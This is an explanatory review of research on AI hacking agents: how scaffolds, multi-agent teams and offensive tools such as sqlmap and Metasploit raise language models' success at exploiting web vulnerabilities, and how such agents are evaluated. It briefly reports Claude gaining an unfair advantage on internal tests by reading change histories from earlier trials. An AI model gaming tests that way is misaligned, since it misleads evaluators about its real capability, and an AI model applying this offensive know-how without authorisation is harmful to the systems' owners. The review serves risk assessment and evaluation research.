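# Teams of AI hacking agents and their use of offensive security tools

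## How a language model becomes a hacking agent

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes a hacking agent when it runs inside a program that carries out the commands it writes and shows it the results. This cycle repeats until the agent gets into its target or runs out of budget. Security companies use such agents to test their clients' defences, and attackers can use the same ones. Developers call the model the base model and everything around it the scaffold: the prompts, the tools, the memory and, if there are several agents, the division of work among them.

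The same base model can fail at a break-in when a person simply prompts it, and succeed as part of a larger system, or scaffold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and model together. In its example, which is not about security, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the tasks and the grading and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. The model stayed the same, but it is unclear from the two scores how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

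Attackers can make changes of this kind too. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open model and an existing scaffold, and limited themselves to eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. Without outside help or a stronger model, they raised the agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. Some of their methods retrained the model, while others only changed the scaffold or allowed more attempts. They argue that a risk assessment should consider how capable an adversary could make the agent, as well as how capable it is when tested. Holding the scaffold fixed makes sense for comparing two models, but the resulting scores are poor estimates of what an attacker could do with either one. Estimating that requires testing the strongest system an attacker could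 plausibly build around the model.

### Vulnerabilities and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that allows behaviour its creators did not intend. An exploit is a program or sequence of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the system's maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists. NIST, the US standards institute, also describes the vulnerability as "previously unknown" in its glossary entry *zero day attack*. A one-day is a disclosed vulnerability that the target's owner has not yet patched.

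Experiments on language models sometimes use "zero-day" in a weaker sense. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) used flaws that were already public but had been disclosed after the model's training data ended. They withheld the descriptions, so the agent had to find each flaw unaided. A specific vulnerability can also be new when its class is well known. Zhu and colleagues give the example of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers have known about this class since at least 2011, and attackers still used an instance of it against Microsoft in 2021. A model that has read about old flaws may therefore have a lot to go on when it looks for new ones.

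Most intrusions take several steps. MITRE, a US non-profit, catalogues attacker behaviour and sorts attackers' goals into 15 "tactics". Roughly, the attacker gathers information about possible targets (reconnaissance), gets into the network (initial access), gains higher-level permissions (privilege escalation), moves on to other machines (lateral movement) and finally does what they came to do, such as stealing data or disrupting the system. The middle steps matter because attackers can often enter a network with ordinary access but need more to reach their objective, according to the US cyber defence agency CISA.

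The steps of a penetration test, in which people with permission imitate a real attack to find weaknesses, do not follow a strict order. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) shows discovery and attack as a loop, because a successful attack often reveals things the tester could not see before. In most tests, testers look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a survey and comparison of AI penetration-testing systems, that these systems typically start with one sentence or one web address and can go on to perform hundreds of operations.

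### The agent loop

Hacking agents run on the same basic loop as programming agents. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's task.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the service that runs the model. That service converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers standing for fragments of text, and the model generates new tokens in response.
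3. The response is either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command in a terminal.
4. If it is a request, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
5. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle continues until the model produces a message with no tool request in it.

In this design, the scaffold stores the history and resends it at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. This lets the run continue but can lose details. If the shorter version leaves out a password that the agent found two hours earlier, the agent may have to find it again.

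### More agents, better tools, outside memory

One way to extend the loop is to run several loops. A planner decides what to attempt next and gives each sub-agent one bounded task, which the sub-agent works on in its own context window before reporting back. The sub-agents are often the same base model with different instructions. Peng and colleagues find that most team designs divide the work into planning, carrying out commands and summarising the results. Some designs fix the order in which the agents act. Others, such as Zhu and colleagues' HPTSA, let a managing agent choose which specialist to call as the evidence comes in.

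Developers can also give the model better tools without changing the loop. A capable model can already do a great deal with a terminal, including writing its own programs. But a specialised tool reduces a long, error-prone procedure to a single call, and its output is usually shorter and tidier than raw terminal output.

The remaining extension is to store information outside the model's context. The simplest form is a file of notes. Several penetration-testing systems instead keep a tree, with the target at the root and possible lines of attack as branches, and mark each task as completed, pending or failed. The scaffold can then show the model only the part of the tree relevant to the current task, and the agent can return to a pending task when a line of attack fails. Other systems use a graph that records which tasks depend on which. Memory can also last beyond a single run. Anthropic's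 2026 workshop *Agents that remember* taught developers to give an agent lasting memory and to condense transcripts of past sessions into notes for later ones.

An agent system's structure is the number of agents and how they pass work to one another. Tool access is what any of those agents can do to the outside world. A developer can vary the two separately, and could give a single agent all of a team's tools or give a team only a terminal. Many systems change both at once. In HPTSA, for example, the six specialists have their own prompts and reference documents, and two of them also have an extra attack tool. When a team like that outperforms a plain single agent, the result alone does not show that teamwork was the reason.

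Researchers disagree about which systems count as multi-agent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts general-purpose systems into types that include "tool-augmented" and "multi-agent", although nearly every multi-agent system has tools too. It lists Incalmo, which turns a model's high-level intentions into working commands, as multi-agent, while Peng and colleagues discuss it as an enhanced single agent. Peng and colleagues also point out that the developers of one system call it single-agent even though it contains a separate summarising role, which other developers count as an agent. Any claim that teams outperform single agents, or the reverse, therefore depends partly on how the systems were classified.

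### What the tools take in and return

Scanners come in two main kinds. A port scanner takes a range of network addresses and returns a list of the machines that responded, the open ports on each, and often a guess at the software and version behind each port. It does not identify vulnerabilities. A vulnerability scanner compares what it observes with a database of known weaknesses and returns the matches. NIST warns that vulnerability scanners produce many false positives and miss many real vulnerabilities. They also tend to treat each weakness in isolation, so they can rate two flaws as minor when the combination is serious. They are of little use against a true zero-day, because the flaw is not yet in the database.

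A fuzzer takes a program and usually some sample inputs. It generates many variations, runs the program on them and returns the inputs that made it crash or misbehave. Unlike a signature-based scanner, it can find flaws that nobody has catalogued. A person or agent then has to work out why the program failed and whether an attacker could use the failure.

An agent gives an exploitation framework a known vulnerability to exploit, the target's address and some settings. The framework then runs a ready-made attack from its library, which either fails or gives the agent some form of access to the target. If the library has a suitable exploit, the agent does not have to write one.

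A tool server takes a structured request from the scaffold, passes it to the program behind the server and returns the result in a form the model can read. It adds no attack technique of its own, but it makes a program such as a scanner easier for the model to call. The usual standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the version set out by Model Context Protocol (2026), the scaffold's side of the connection can ask a server at the start which capabilities it supports. According to Model Context Protocol's account of the architecture, the server can run on the same machine or elsewhere. Each added tool takes up some of the context window, because the scaffold has to describe it in the prompt.

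### How evaluators test and score agents

The most common test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained exercise that the agent solves by recovering a hidden string called the flag. The agent gets a description and often some files, and a program checks the answer. Difficulty varies widely. One of the sets that Wei and colleagues used, InterCode CTF, comes from a competition for high school students, while Cybench draws its 40 tasks from four other hacking competitions. A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers, where an attack must go through many stages of a real intrusion. Ranges cost more to build, and they test whether an agent can connect one step to the next.

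Evaluators usually cap each attempt with a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may read and write. The cap matters when comparing a team with a lone agent. If the team uses five times as many tokens, its higher score may come entirely from the extra computing rather than the division of labour. A cap on attempts also counts only the computing used during the attack, which Wei and colleagues distinguish from computing used beforehand to improve the agent.

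Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do, for example through better prompts or a larger budget. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Anthropic advises that when one of the strongest models fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent.

An ablation removes one part of a system and repeats the test to measure what that part contributed. To learn whether a planner helps, an evaluator would remove it and keep the tools and budget the same. An ablation can understate a part's contribution when the system has another way to do the same work. For example, an agent that loses its scanner may write a script that does much the same job.

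Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat each task. The usual summary is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the agent solves a particular task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

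pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and 89% in ten. Measuring the chance of at least one success suits attackers, who often need only one and, as Wei and colleagues note, can usually tell when they have it. In practice nobody knows an agent's true success rate, so Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times by default and calculated the chance that k runs drawn at random from those 12 would include a success. If c of n runs succeed, that chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. They then averaged the result over all the tasks.

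The order of those operations matters, because putting an average success rate into the simple formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of half the tasks in a test on any one attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 20%, which the formula converts to 67% of tasks solved within five attempts. The agent would actually solve 46% on average, and more attempts could never raise that above 50%.

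Real attempts also affect one another. Wei and colleagues separate targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own machine, from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. A login page may lock the account after several failures, and a network may block the attacker's address or log more closely. For targets that can't be reset, they set k to 1. Test environments can also retain traces of earlier trials by accident. Anthropic caught Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the change history left by earlier trials. A shortage of computer memory can also make a whole batch of trials fail together. An agent that carries notes from one attempt to the next is really making one long attempt, which may go better than the formula predicts if the notes are good and worse if they keep leading it back to the same failed approach.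 A pass@10 score from an exercise that resets each time could therefore overstate how well the same agent would do against a live company network, where the first conspicuous failure may alert the defenders.

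## Reasons a team or better tools might help

There are four main reasons to expect a team, or an agent with better tools, to succeed where the same base model fails alone. A lone agent's context can fill with irrelevant output. It can also get stuck on one line of attack. A maintained tool may carry out a step more reliably than commands the model writes on the spot. Finally, a team usually makes more attempts, so it searches more widely. Only the first two reasons are really arguments for using several agents, and even those problems may have simpler solutions.

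### Four possible causes

Hacking agents have to read a lot of text. Zhu and colleagues found that the code of web pages made up the vast majority of the tokens their agents read, so they removed images, styling and other irrelevant parts first. *PentestGPT* (2023) identified lost context as the main cause of failed penetration tests, at a time when GPT-4 could handle only 8,000 tokens. Context windows are now much larger, but a model can still overlook a password buried in a long history. In a team, a sub-agent can read thousands of lines of scanner output and report only the relevant ones, which keeps the rest out of the other agents' context.

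A team may also help when an agent gets stuck on one approach. Zhu and colleagues chose a team partly because a lone agent that had tried one type of vulnerability struggled to go back and try another. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, still list premature commitment to one path among the common causes of failure. A planner hasn't spent its recent steps on the failing approach, and it can start a sub-agent whose context doesn't include that approach.

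There is some evidence that a model's own history can make it perform worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them a list of words with a number for each, then asking them to keep a running total as words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy still fell as the turns went on. Planting wrong totals in the history made accuracy at the hundredth turn fall further, even in very large models. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and removing earlier history reduced it in the others. Sub-agents could therefore help by starting with a fresh context, but probably less so with current models, which usually reason first.

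Better tools might help because every command a model writes is a chance to make a mistake, while an exploitation framework contains code that other people have already tested. Sinha and colleagues make the same general argument for moving work from models to reliable programs, but they note that the model still has to choose the right tool and call it correctly. A tool also can't help with a step it doesn't cover.

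More attempts help too, but they don't require a team, since the attacker can simply run a lone agent several times.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Small differences in reliability matter a lot when an attack has many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any failure ends the attack. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. For 32 steps:

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

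0.98^32 ≈ 0.52

Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 2% per step nearly triples the chance of success. Sinha and colleagues also rearrange the formula to show that an agent with per-step reliability p can complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For a 50% success rate, that is about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. A tool that makes each step slightly more reliable could therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

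Retries change the result even more, but it matters what the agent retries:

| Strategy for a 32-step attack | 95% per step | 98% per step |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 19% | 52% |
| Two attempts at the whole attack | 35% | 77% |
| Up to two attempts at each step | 92% | 99% |

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, letting the agent retry a failed step once adds only about 5% to the number of steps it carries out. Restarting the whole attack instead would take 12 attempts to reach the same 92% chance of success. This is a good argument for checking each step, whether a planner, a tool or the agent itself does the checking.

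*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a puzzle of over a million moves by sampling at least three answers for each move and choosing among them by vote. The results of hacking are harder to check than moves in a puzzle. A login either works or doesn't, but when a test for a vulnerability finds nothing, the agent often can't tell whether the page is safe or the test was wrong. Retrying also works only if the failed attempt did no harm.

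The retry figures depend heavily on the assumption that tries are independent. Suppose four out of every five failed steps fail because the agent doesn't know how to do them, and the fifth fails through bad luck. A second try then raises the 19% to about 27%, instead of 92%. Real failures seem to cluster in this way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of test results from METR, an independent evaluator. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

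It is also unclear whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that it does, measuring task length by how long a human would need. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's measurements, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds.

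Zhao shows that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might fail 1% of steps on half of all networks and 20% on the other half. Its average failure rate starts at 10.5%. After ten steps, most of the surviving attempts are on the easy networks, so the average falls to about 3%, even though the rate never changed on any one network. The 32-step calculation also relies on an average, so it shows why reliability matters but is a poor forecast for any particular attack.

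### What coordination costs

Passing work between agents can lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this point with a standard result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a lone agent can see, and M a message that another agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal agent that sees everything does at least as well as one that sees only the summary. Real agents are not ideal, and a summary may be easier to use than the original. Hacking agents also collect new information as they go, which the formula leaves out, although a lone agent could usually collect the same information given enough time.

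A planner can also pass its mistakes on to its sub-agents. If it misreads a scan and sends them all to the wrong machine, those that never see the original scan may be unable to notice the error.

Each message uses tokens twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives the approximate total computing for a chain with L handovers as (L + 1)x + 2mL, where x is the computing each agent uses and m is the length of each message. If five agents work in sequence and pass on 1,000-token reports, the four handovers use 8,000 tokens.

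A team can use fewer tokens than a lone agent. Most scaffolds resend the history at every step, so if each step adds 1,000 tokens, a lone agent reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps. Four sub-agents doing 25 steps each would read about 1.3 million, plus the tokens in their handovers. In practice, teams tend to use more tokens because they discuss more, repeat work and try more things.

### Measurements outside security

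*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison. It tested nine models on six sets of tasks, as lone agents and in four team designs, for 260 combinations. One design had a planner, one had agents debating as equals, one combined the two, and one had agents working separately until a final step joined their outputs. All had the same tools and prompts. The table gives the average score for lone agents and the relative change for the best and worst team designs.

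| Tasks | Lone agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks, including some security | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Overall, using a team had an average effect close to zero (−0.3%). The financial tasks split easily into parts, so one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks mostly had to be done in order. In one example, a team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although only the crafting needed an agent.

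An intrusion has both kinds of work. Several agents can examine different machines at the same time, but none can use a machine to reach others until the team has broken into it. These results suggest that a team should help most when there are many possible targets and least when there is a single long sequence of steps.

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to make results worse once a lone agent solves about 45% of tasks. This threshold would matter a lot for security because models keep improving, but the evidence for the exact number is weak. It is the ratio of two statistical estimates, one indistinguishable from zero and the other only suggestive after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The threshold correctly predicted results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software engineering and command-line work, but each score there came from only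 20 tasks. There were also exceptions. One team design improved on lone agents that already scored 63% on office tasks, and the planner-led team did worst on the command-line tasks, where lone agents scored only 34%. It seems reasonable to expect smaller gains as lone agents improve, but not to treat 45% as a rule.

The drawbacks were easier to see. Planner-led teams took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a lone agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per token. The agents' work overlapped by 41% to 50%, depending on the design. Kim and colleagues also found that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a planner checked their work. Those figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the lone agent's rate.

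### Separating teamwork from spending

When a team beats a lone agent, it has often used more computing power. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, a team of Claude models beat a lone Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research test. But on a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. What counts as one attempt by a hacking team can also include several tries. In one recorded run of Zhu and colleagues' system, which counts as a single attempt, the manager called the same specialist three times, and only the third call exploited the flaw the researchers were looking for.

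*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared when the lone model could produce several answers and take a vote. Many of the original advantages were small enough to be due to chance. In the clearest example, which uses data from Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents reached 71.5%. But a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%, so the debate used more computation and made the results worse.

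Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these numbers don't show how often teams fail in general. Still, repeated attempts should be at least as hard for teams to beat in hacking, because an attacker can usually tell which attempt worked, whereas voting can discard a correct answer that is in the minority.

Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for a fair test, a comparison can show that teamwork helps only if the lone agent has at least as large a budget as the team. It can show that teamwork doesn't help if the lone agent does as well on the same budget or less. The evaluator also has to choose which budget to compare. Agents working in parallel may use more tokens but finish sooner, which could matter to an attacker in a hurry. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, which doesn't guarantee equal spending.

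Comparing lone agents and teams at a single token budget can also mislead. Tran and Kiela tested both on questions that require several facts, limiting the tokens each could use for reasoning. With 100 tokens, debating agents averaged 37.0% and lone agents 29.0%, though that was too few tokens for either to reason usefully. With 1,000 tokens, lone agents led, 41.8% to 38.8%, and with 10,000 the two were almost level. Plotting success against token budget shows where one approach overtakes the other. The UK AI Security Institute measures success at different token budgets in its simulated networks.

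### Predictions that distinguish the causes

If cluttered contexts are the problem, a team's advantage should grow with the length of the attack and mostly disappear when a lone agent gets good notes and a trimmed history. Tran and Kiela tested a version of this by damaging the text a model had to work from. A team that passed work along in sequence overtook the lone agent when random words replaced 70% of the text, but the lone agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. The second result is some evidence against the clutter explanation, because irrelevant sentences are closer to what a scanner produces. However, a few extra sentences are much easier to handle than hours of logs.

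If agents fail because they get stuck, a planner should help even on short tasks that have several possible ways in, but make little difference when there is only one. Restarting a lone agent with a list of what it has already tried should also provide much of the same benefit.

Better tools should help a lone agent about as much as they help a team. The gain should be largest when the agent has the right idea but gets the commands wrong, and close to zero when no tool can do the step. If a team loses most of its advantage over a lone agent once that agent gets the same tools, the advantage probably didn't come mainly from dividing the work.

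If teams outperform a lone agent only because they search more widely, a lone agent given several independent attempts should match them at the same total cost. A team that still did better would have to be choosing its attempts more effectively, for example by using what one sub-agent learned to decide where to send the next.

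## Controlled tests of planner-led teams

HPTSA, a team of agents that Zhu and colleagues built at the University of Illinois in 2024, provides the best-known evidence that a team can succeed where a lone agent fails. It exploited about twice as many vulnerabilities as a lone agent using the same base model, but the sample was small and the team had advantages other than teamwork. Later tests are larger and somewhat better controlled, and their results are mixed.

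### How HPTSA works

HPTSA has three levels. A planner explores the website and decides which pages to attack and what kinds of flaw to look for. It passes instructions to a team manager, which chooses among six specialists. Four of them each handle one class of web vulnerability:

- cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run a script in other users' browsers
- SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into the site's input
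- cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request
- template injection, in which an attacker gets the software that builds the site's pages to run code

The other two specialists are an agent that runs the web vulnerability scanner ZAP and a general web-hacking agent. When a specialist reports back, the manager can send it out again with more detailed instructions or try another.

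All six specialists could use a web browser, a terminal and files. The SQL injection agent also had sqlmap, a program that automates such attacks. The researchers gave each specialist five or six documents found by hand on the web. It is unclear whether they chose the documents for each class of flaw or for each individual flaw, which would have helped the agents much more. The researchers also adjusted the prompts for each target to supply necessary details, such as a user account.

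The test set contained 14 vulnerabilities in open-source web software, including a ticketing system and a mail server. All became public between February and May 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version tested. Their severity scores ranged from 4.2 to 9.8 out of 10. Zhu and colleagues reproduced each vulnerability in a sandbox and read the agents' records to confirm each success.

### The results and how uncertain they are

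HPTSA exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded (pass@1). These rates were 2.0 and 4.3 times those of a lone GPT-4 agent, respectively. The pass@5 of a lone agent given a description of the flaw was 1.8 times the team's. These figures come from the version of the paper published in 2026. The first version, from June 2024, used 15 vulnerabilities and reported a pass@5 of 53%.

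Two conventional tools, ZAP and the exploitation framework Metasploit, scored 0%. Metasploit's score is not surprising, because it mostly contains attacks on known flaws. MetaGPT, a general-purpose team of agents, also scored 0%, so having several agents wasn't enough by itself. HPTSA exploited nothing when it used either of two open models instead of GPT-4, and it did no better with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 than with GPT-4.

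Zhu and colleagues also ran three ablations. They replaced the specialists with one generic agent, took away the documents, and removed the hierarchy so that the system called specialists at random. The table converts their percentages and ratios into approximate counts, assuming five attempts at each vulnerability.

| System | Successful attempts (of 70) | Vulnerabilities exploited (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
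| Full HPTSA | 13 | 6 |
| Without documents | 6 | 5 |
| One generic agent instead of specialists | 6 | 3 |
| Specialists called at random | 1 | 1 |
| Lone agent | 3 | 3 |

The headline comparison is therefore between 6 vulnerabilities exploited by the team and 3 by the lone agent. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 18% to 71% for the team and 5% to 51% for the lone agent. Both systems faced the same vulnerabilities, so the comparison is a little more informative than those intervals suggest. But even in the most favourable case, where the team exploited everything the lone agent did plus three more, two equally good systems would produce three differences that all favoured the same system a quarter of the time.

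Counting attempts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because five attempts at the same flaw are far from independent. If all 140 attempts were independent, a gap as large as 13 against 3 would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

The two success rates also suggest that the team failed consistently on some vulnerabilities. If every attempt had an 18% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.82^5 ≈ 63% of the vulnerabilities, or about nine of the 14. The team managed six, apparently succeeding in more than 40% of its attempts on those and in none on the other eight. Some of that unevenness could be luck, but it suggests that more attempts would have helped the team much less than the formula predicts.

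The lone agent's three successes, by contrast, seem to have been on three different vulnerabilities, which is close to what independent attempts would produce. The team's advantage fell from 4.3 times to 2.0 times as the number of attempts rose from one to five because the team was more reliable on flaws it could exploit, while the lone agent was still exploiting new ones. At the same rate, the lone agent would match the team's 42% after about 13 attempts. Three successes are too few to put much trust in that rate, but a test with 20 attempts each would have been very informative.

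### Where HPTSA's advantage came from

Each system got five attempts, but their budgets weren't equal, because one HPTSA attempt can include several specialist runs and Zhu and colleagues did not match the systems' token use. If an average attempt included three specialist runs, the team's five attempts would contain 15, slightly more than the 13 attempts that might have let the lone agent match the team.

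Without the documents, the team had fewer than half as many successful attempts, although it still exploited about five of the 14 vulnerabilities. Only one specialist had ZAP and only one had sqlmap, so replacing the specialists would have removed both tools as well. No ablation removed the tools alone, so their separate contribution is unknown. Sqlmap was most likely to help with the three vulnerabilities that were SQL injections.

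When a generic agent replaced the specialists, the system exploited about three vulnerabilities, the same as the lone agent. It still had a planner and a manager, so these seem to have added little to that number without specialists to direct. The specialists had their own prompts, documents and tools, so it is hard to say how much of their value came from dividing the work.

Calling specialists at random had the largest effect, reducing pass@1 by a factor of 13. This shows that specialists need sensible direction. It doesn't measure the benefit of having a planner, because the random version did worse than the lone agent, which already decides for itself what kind of attack to try.

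The experiment did not include a single agent with all the documents, both extra tools and as many tokens as the team. If such an agent had also exploited six vulnerabilities, the results would not have shown any advantage to using a team.

### CVE-Bench

Several of the same researchers soon tested a version of HPTSA on more vulnerabilities. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 flaws in web applications, all with severity scores of at least 9.0. An agent could succeed in any of eight ways, such as reading a protected database table or logging in as an administrator, and a program checked the result.

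The study compared three systems, all using GPT-4o. T-Agent was the HPTSA-style team. Cy-Agent was a simple lone agent designed for capture-the-flag tasks. AutoGPT was a general-purpose lone agent that summarises what it has seen, criticises its own reasoning and plans the next step. T-Agent did much better than Cy-Agent, but AutoGPT had the highest success rate within five attempts and cost less than half as much as T-Agent.

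| System | Average tokens per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cy-Agent | 170,000 | $0.60 |
| AutoGPT | 296,000 | $0.80 |
| T-Agent | 636,000 | $1.70 |

These costs are for the harder version of the test, in which agents had no description of the flaw and the best result was 13%. The figures for agents with a description are less clear, because the paper's results section gives a maximum of 25% while its introduction gives 13% for the teams.

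All three systems were limited to 30 iterations. For T-Agent, however, one iteration was a command from the supervisor to a specialist, which could then take several actions. The limit therefore restricted the lone agents more than the team.

Much of T-Agent's success depended on sqlmap. When the agents had no description of the flaw, 68% of T-Agent's successful attacks involved database access, compared with none of AutoGPT's. But access to sqlmap can't fully explain T-Agent's success, because Cy-Agent also tried to use the tool on most of the targets. T-Agent may have used it better.

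One of T-Agent's successes shows how a supervisor can hinder a specialist. The SQL specialist used sqlmap to find a weak point in a billing system and reported it. The supervisor, which had seen only a summary, then told the specialist to write its own attack without the tool. Twelve attempts failed before the specialist went back to sqlmap and extracted the data. A lone agent could have made the same mistake, but this specialist stopped using the right tool because its supervisor told it to.

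### D-CIPHER

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner more directly, using 200 capture-the-flag tasks from a university competition. The planner explores the task briefly, then delegates one job at a time to an executor. Each executor starts with a fresh history, sees only its last five actions and results in full, and returns a summary. A third agent, the auto-prompter, explores the task beforehand and writes the planner's opening instructions.

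The whole system could spend at most $3 per task. This limit is a better control than an equal number of attempts because it covered every call by every agent.

| Version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19% | 10.5% |
| Without planner | 14% | 9% |
| Without auto-prompter | 22% | 9.5% |

Without the planner, the team completed ten fewer tasks with Claude and three fewer with GPT-4o. If the tasks in the two Claude runs were separate random samples, a gap of ten would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The result is better evidence than HPTSA's, but it is still not strong.

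In the other ablation, the researchers removed the auto-prompter. With Claude, the system then solved six more tasks, so more agents are not always better. Most of the improvement was in exploiting flaws in compiled programs, where the success rate rose from 13% to 28%. The auto-prompter did save money, though, and with GPT-4o the system solved slightly fewer tasks without it.

The version without a planner also had a disadvantage that had little to do with planning. Its single executor was limited to 100 rounds, while the full system could keep starting new executors until it reached the $3 limit or the planner used up its 30 rounds. This difference could matter on long tasks, though not on those that both versions could solve in a few rounds. A lone agent that restarted with a summary of its own work would be a fairer comparison.

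Udeshi and colleagues also paired strong planners with weaker executors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet directing the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 13% of the tasks, compared with 19% when Sonnet did both jobs. An existing single agent using Sonnet also scored 13%. Pairing GPT-4o with a smaller model reduced its score from 10.5% to 6.5%. Only one of the five pairings did better than using the strong model in every role, and the difference was slight. The executor had to do much of the difficult work in these tasks, and good instructions couldn't make up for a weak executor.

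### A common retest in 2026

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful later comparison, though its main subject is a lone agent that revises its own scaffold after each failure. It tests that agent against three existing teams and several lone agents, all run on four open models in the same sandbox with the same security programs installed. The teams are T-Agent, D-CIPHER and VulnBot, which passes work through fixed stages of collecting information, scanning and exploiting. The tests include CVE-Bench twice, once with descriptions of the flaws and once without.

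The table shows the average success rate across the four models. The plain lone agent had 16 attempts, the security-specific lone agents and the teams had four, and the self-revising agent had up to 16.

| Test | Plain lone agent | Security-specific lone agent | Team | Self-revising agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (D-CIPHER) | 26% | 24% | 29% | 38% |
| AutoPenBench (VulnBot) | 45% | 33% | 30% | 66% |
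| CVE-Bench, no description (T-Agent) | 17% | 18% | 24% | 31% |
| CVE-Bench, with description (T-Agent) | 31% | 22% | 28% | 38% |

The teams beat the security-specific lone agents in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and test. All three exceptions were on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks. VulnBot also lost to the plain lone agent on AutoPenBench with every model. Its fixed stages might be the reason, since other systems could go back for more information at any time, but the comparison didn't test the stages separately from VulnBot's other features.

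T-Agent's results were less impressive once token use was taken into account. On CVE-Bench, it used 26 to 31 times as many tokens per run as the security-specific lone agent. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, T-Agent's four attempts at a target without a description took 8.8 million input tokens, almost exactly as many as 16 attempts by the plain lone agent. Without descriptions, T-Agent exploited seven of the 40 vulnerabilities and the plain agent six. With descriptions, T-Agent used more tokens than the plain agent but exploited eight vulnerabilities to its 11.

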